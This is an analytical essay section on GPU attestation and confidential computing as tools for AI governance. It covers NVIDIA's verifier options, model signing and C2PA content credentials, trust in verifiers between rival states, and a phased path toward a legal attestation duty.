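Private demand for attestation comes from "confidential computing", in which a processor encrypts a job's data in memory to shield it from the machine's owner. According to NVIDIA, model owners fear that the cloud firm will copy their weights, customers fear that the model owner or the cloud firm will read their data, and the cloud firm fears that a customer's software is malicious. Confidential computing mainly addresses the first two.

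Confidential computing slows chips less than it once did. NVIDIA measured up to 98 per cent of normal performance when running models on Blackwell chips with it turned on, though jobs made up of many small tasks lose more. Even a 2 per cent loss across 60,000 chips is equivalent to losing 1,200 of them, so an operator without privacy-conscious customers has a reason to leave it off.

Only half of the AI leaders surveyed by Fortanix, which sells confidential computing, could fully verify that their data was protected while a model was running (Fortanix (2026)). The company has an interest in finding a gap, and people who can verify protection may still accept machines without it. But its main markets, such as banks, hospitals and governments, have large budgets and legal duties to protect data.

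Privacy customers could pay for most of what a governance scheme needs. Suppose attesting to a regulator would cost a cloud firm 30, of which 25 is for suitable chips, software and trained staff. If its privacy customers have already paid for those, the extra cost is 5, and getting an export licence slightly faster might be worth that much to the firm. NVIDIA reduces the cost further by including attestation in its fleet-monitoring service, as ServerNews describes.

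But customers who want privacy only need proof about the machines they rent. They have no reason to send that proof to a government or to care whether the cloud firm's other chips can attest. Confidential computing also stops the cloud firm from seeing what its customers run. Ansari cites proposals for cloud firms to keep records for regulators, but a firm that can't see inside a job can record little more than the customer's name and the hours used. Confidential computing could therefore reduce oversight unless the protected software also produces a record that regulators can read.

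A pilot by the UK AI Security Institute suggests how the two aims can fit together. According to Baker and colleagues, the institute used confidential computing to run safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. In such a test, the developer can keep its weights private and the tester can keep its questions private. Attestation gives both sides something they couldn't easily get from a contract, so safety testing is a good place for a government to become a relying party.

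### Signed models and marked pictures

Two related standards also need someone to act on a signature. One applies to model files. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and detect a change. The signed list also gives a verifier in chip attestation reference values for the model, which NVIDIA's firmware values don't cover.

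The other standard, C2PA, applies to pictures, video and sound. A camera or editing program attaches "content credentials", a signed record of a file's origin and edits. Leica began selling a camera with this feature in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach credentials to every photo taken with their camera app.

| | Who signs | Who has to act on the signature | Signs of adoption |
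|---|---|---|---|
| **Model signing** | The model's developer | Companies that download and run models | NVIDIA began signing models in its own catalogue in 2025; Hugging Face, with about two million models by late 2025, did not require signatures |
| **Content credentials** | Cameras, editing programs and AI image generators | Social media platforms, which have to keep and show the record | In October 2025, one of eight platforms told viewers that a marked video was AI-generated |

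The last figure comes from a test in which *Washington Post* journalists uploaded an AI-generated video with content credentials. Only YouTube disclosed the video's origin, and viewers had to open the description to see it. One test is weak evidence, and platforms may have improved since, but the result fits their incentives, because a platform gains little from showing credentials. Many platforms also remove such data when they compress a file.

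Model signing should be easier to spread, because a company can benefit from it whatever other companies do. It can set its servers to load only models from developers it trusts, much as companies once adopted SSH for their own machines. Content credentials depend more on what others do, like web certificates before browsers began to warn about sites without them.

The EU's marking duty requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a form that machines can detect. It doesn't require them to use C2PA. The four-month transition for existing systems ended only three days ago, so it is too early to judge compliance. The EU also allows for a code of practice on marking, but following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

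This duty will produce more marks, but it does not require platforms to show them. Suppose 30 per cent of the pictures on a platform are AI-generated and 80 per cent of those were marked by their generators. If the platform keeps every mark, about 8 per cent of unmarked pictures are AI-generated. If it strips half the marks, the figure rises to about 20 per cent, even though the generators marked just as many pictures.

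### Who runs the verifier

NVIDIA's *Integration Options* lists three ways to check the company's chips: NVIDIA's cloud service, a verifier on the customer's machine, and Trust Outpost, which large customers run in their own data centres. The cloud service is the simplest, but NVIDIA says the service collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity. A foreign ministry that used it would therefore tell an American company when its chips were starting confidential jobs and from which network. Trust Outpost keeps local copies of NVIDIA's reference values and certificate data. However, customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it, according to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*.

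Other companies' verifiers are less independent than they look. Intel's service checks Intel processors itself but by default sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA, and if NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. Intel's service can also check the GPU evidence locally, but it still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. Secret Network Foundation's *Verification by Default* (2026) fairly objects to cloud firms vouching for their own machines, but it promotes Intel's service as a neutral alternative even though Intel makes the processors it vouches for.

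Trust in a verifier involves several separate things, and outsiders can take over some more easily than others.

| What the relying party has to trust | Who controls it for NVIDIA GPUs | How others could check or replace it |
|---|---|---|
| **The key belongs to a genuine chip** | NVIDIA, which signs the certificates | Inspectors could certify the keys of chips that they have examined |
| **The reference values describe honest firmware** | NVIDIA, which writes the firmware | Reviewers could rebuild the firmware from its source code, if NVIDIA shared it |
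| **The certificates are still valid** | NVIDIA, which can revoke them | A joint body could publish a list with reasons and hear appeals |
| **The comparison is correct** | Whoever runs the verifier | Anyone can already do this, since NVIDIA's reference values are public |

A foreign state has good reason to worry about the first three rows. NVIDIA could approve firmware with a back door, and the US government might order it to. Revoking certificates could also shut down AI systems remotely. For example, if a country's hospitals release decryption keys only to chips with valid certificates, revoking those certificates would stop the hospitals' AI systems the next time they started. The US government would have the same worries about Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or planned their own confidential computing.

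A state can partly protect itself by keeping its own list of trusted chips. Birkholz and colleagues describe verifiers that store the keys of individual devices instead of trusting everything a manufacturer endorses. Hospitals could then keep accepting a chip on the list after NVIDIA revoked its certificate, but if NVIDIA revoked it because someone had stolen the key, they would miss that warning.

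For checks between rival states, Baker and colleagues suggest that a chipmaker could transfer the power to approve software to a verifier that both sides choose. But both sides might distrust the chip itself, because its designer or manufacturer could have altered it. Baker and colleagues therefore also propose separate monitoring devices with simple, open designs that both sides have vetted. Inspectors would take apart a random sample to confirm that it matched the design. This is probably the most credible form of neutral verification, but somebody still has to build and test the devices.

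Two research proposals are more modest. *TrustMee* (2026) has each device supply the code needed to check its evidence, so a verifier doesn't need new software for every type of chip. Somebody trustworthy presumably still has to approve that code. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) identifies a GPU by small timing differences in its memory and adds a location check, without using the manufacturer's key. That would reduce dependence on NVIDIA, but it would not show that the firmware is safe.

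Requiring approval from a second verifier in another country is worthwhile only if that verifier has its own source of evidence, such as inspectors. If both verifiers use NVIDIA's reference values, both will approve the same bad firmware. Requiring both approvals also increases downtime. If each verifier is offline 1 per cent of the time, independently, the pair will be unable to approve a machine about 2 per cent of the time.

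### One scheme or several

Standards for attestation are still changing. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), which defines a common format for reference values, was on at least its tenth draft in early 2026. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* follows the sixth draft and warns that this may change. NVIDIA publishes reference values in two formats across its GPUs and network chips, according to the IETF.

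AI providers have created their own incompatible signatures. Anthropic and Google sign parts of a model's reasoning so they can detect tampering when a customer's software sends it back. Ansari points out that these signatures let the provider recognise its own model's work but don't prove to outsiders where it came from. A regulator could not use them without a further standard.

Letting NVIDIA's scheme become the standard would have advantages. It works now on the most widely used AI chips, and a bank is more likely to require one familiar token than to study five. Security researchers could concentrate on finding its flaws. Waiting for a neutral standard might leave buyers with no check for years, while millions more chips go into use.

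The drawback is that a company selling chips would decide which chips pass. Google and Amazon, which also make AI chips, would have to persuade a competitor to vouch for their chips or stay outside the scheme. A rule that named NVIDIA's service would also turn a technical lead into a legal monopoly, and buyers in China would have a strong reason to build a rival scheme.

A sensible compromise is to let chipmakers keep their own evidence formats but agree on a common format for results. Without a common format, four kinds of chip and ten relying parties would need up to 40 separate connections. With one, each kind of chip needs one verifier to produce it and each relying party needs one program to read it, which makes 14. For passport-style checks, Birkholz and colleagues likewise consider common standards more important for results than for evidence. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*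 (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2024), a draft, proposes a reusable set of results to let a relying party apply one policy to different devices and verifiers. The draft described earlier, by Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA engineers, has a similar aim for one combination of processor and GPU.

A common format would let NVIDIA's scheme lead the commercial market without making the scheme permanent, but it would not make the scheme suitable for a treaty, because the format doesn't help a state that distrusts the company filling it in.

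### From reference values to a duty

**Reference values have to come first.** Without them, a verifier can identify a chip but can't tell whether it is running the right software. Chipmakers should publish the values for every supported software version, and AI developers should sign their models. Chipmakers also have to maintain the values. In a sample token that Intel publishes, the certificate for the chip's identity lasts until the year 9999, but the certificates for the reference values expire in late 2027. If a chipmaker stopped renewing them for an old product, working chips would presumably start to fail attestation. Purchase contracts should therefore require renewal for as long as the buyer expects to use the chips.

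The buyer next needs a verifier that it can run or replace. Before relying on it, the buyer should test it with machines that ought to fail, such as one with old firmware and one with debugging switched on. The buyer should also decide what to do when the verifier is offline. A hospital might accept tokens up to 24 hours old, while a developer about to release the weights of its best model would do better to wait.

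The first relying party should already have secrets to protect. A public health service would be a good choice because it also buys a lot of computing and can publish its policy for other buyers to copy. It should begin by recording failures without refusing any machines. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 machines fail attestation in the first month, 28 because of an outdated driver or a fault in the verifier and two for serious reasons. Refusing machines from the first day would have shut out 28 with ordinary faults to stop two. Once operators have fixed the ordinary faults, the service can start refusing machines and say publicly that it does.

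A legal duty makes sense only once operators can see what passes and at least one large buyer depends on the result. The duty should begin with new chips and accept any verifier that meets a published standard. It should also specify which official will use the attestation tokens and what that official may refuse, such as an export licence. An auditor could test enforcement by presenting relying parties with a machine that has out-of-date firmware and counting how many reject it.
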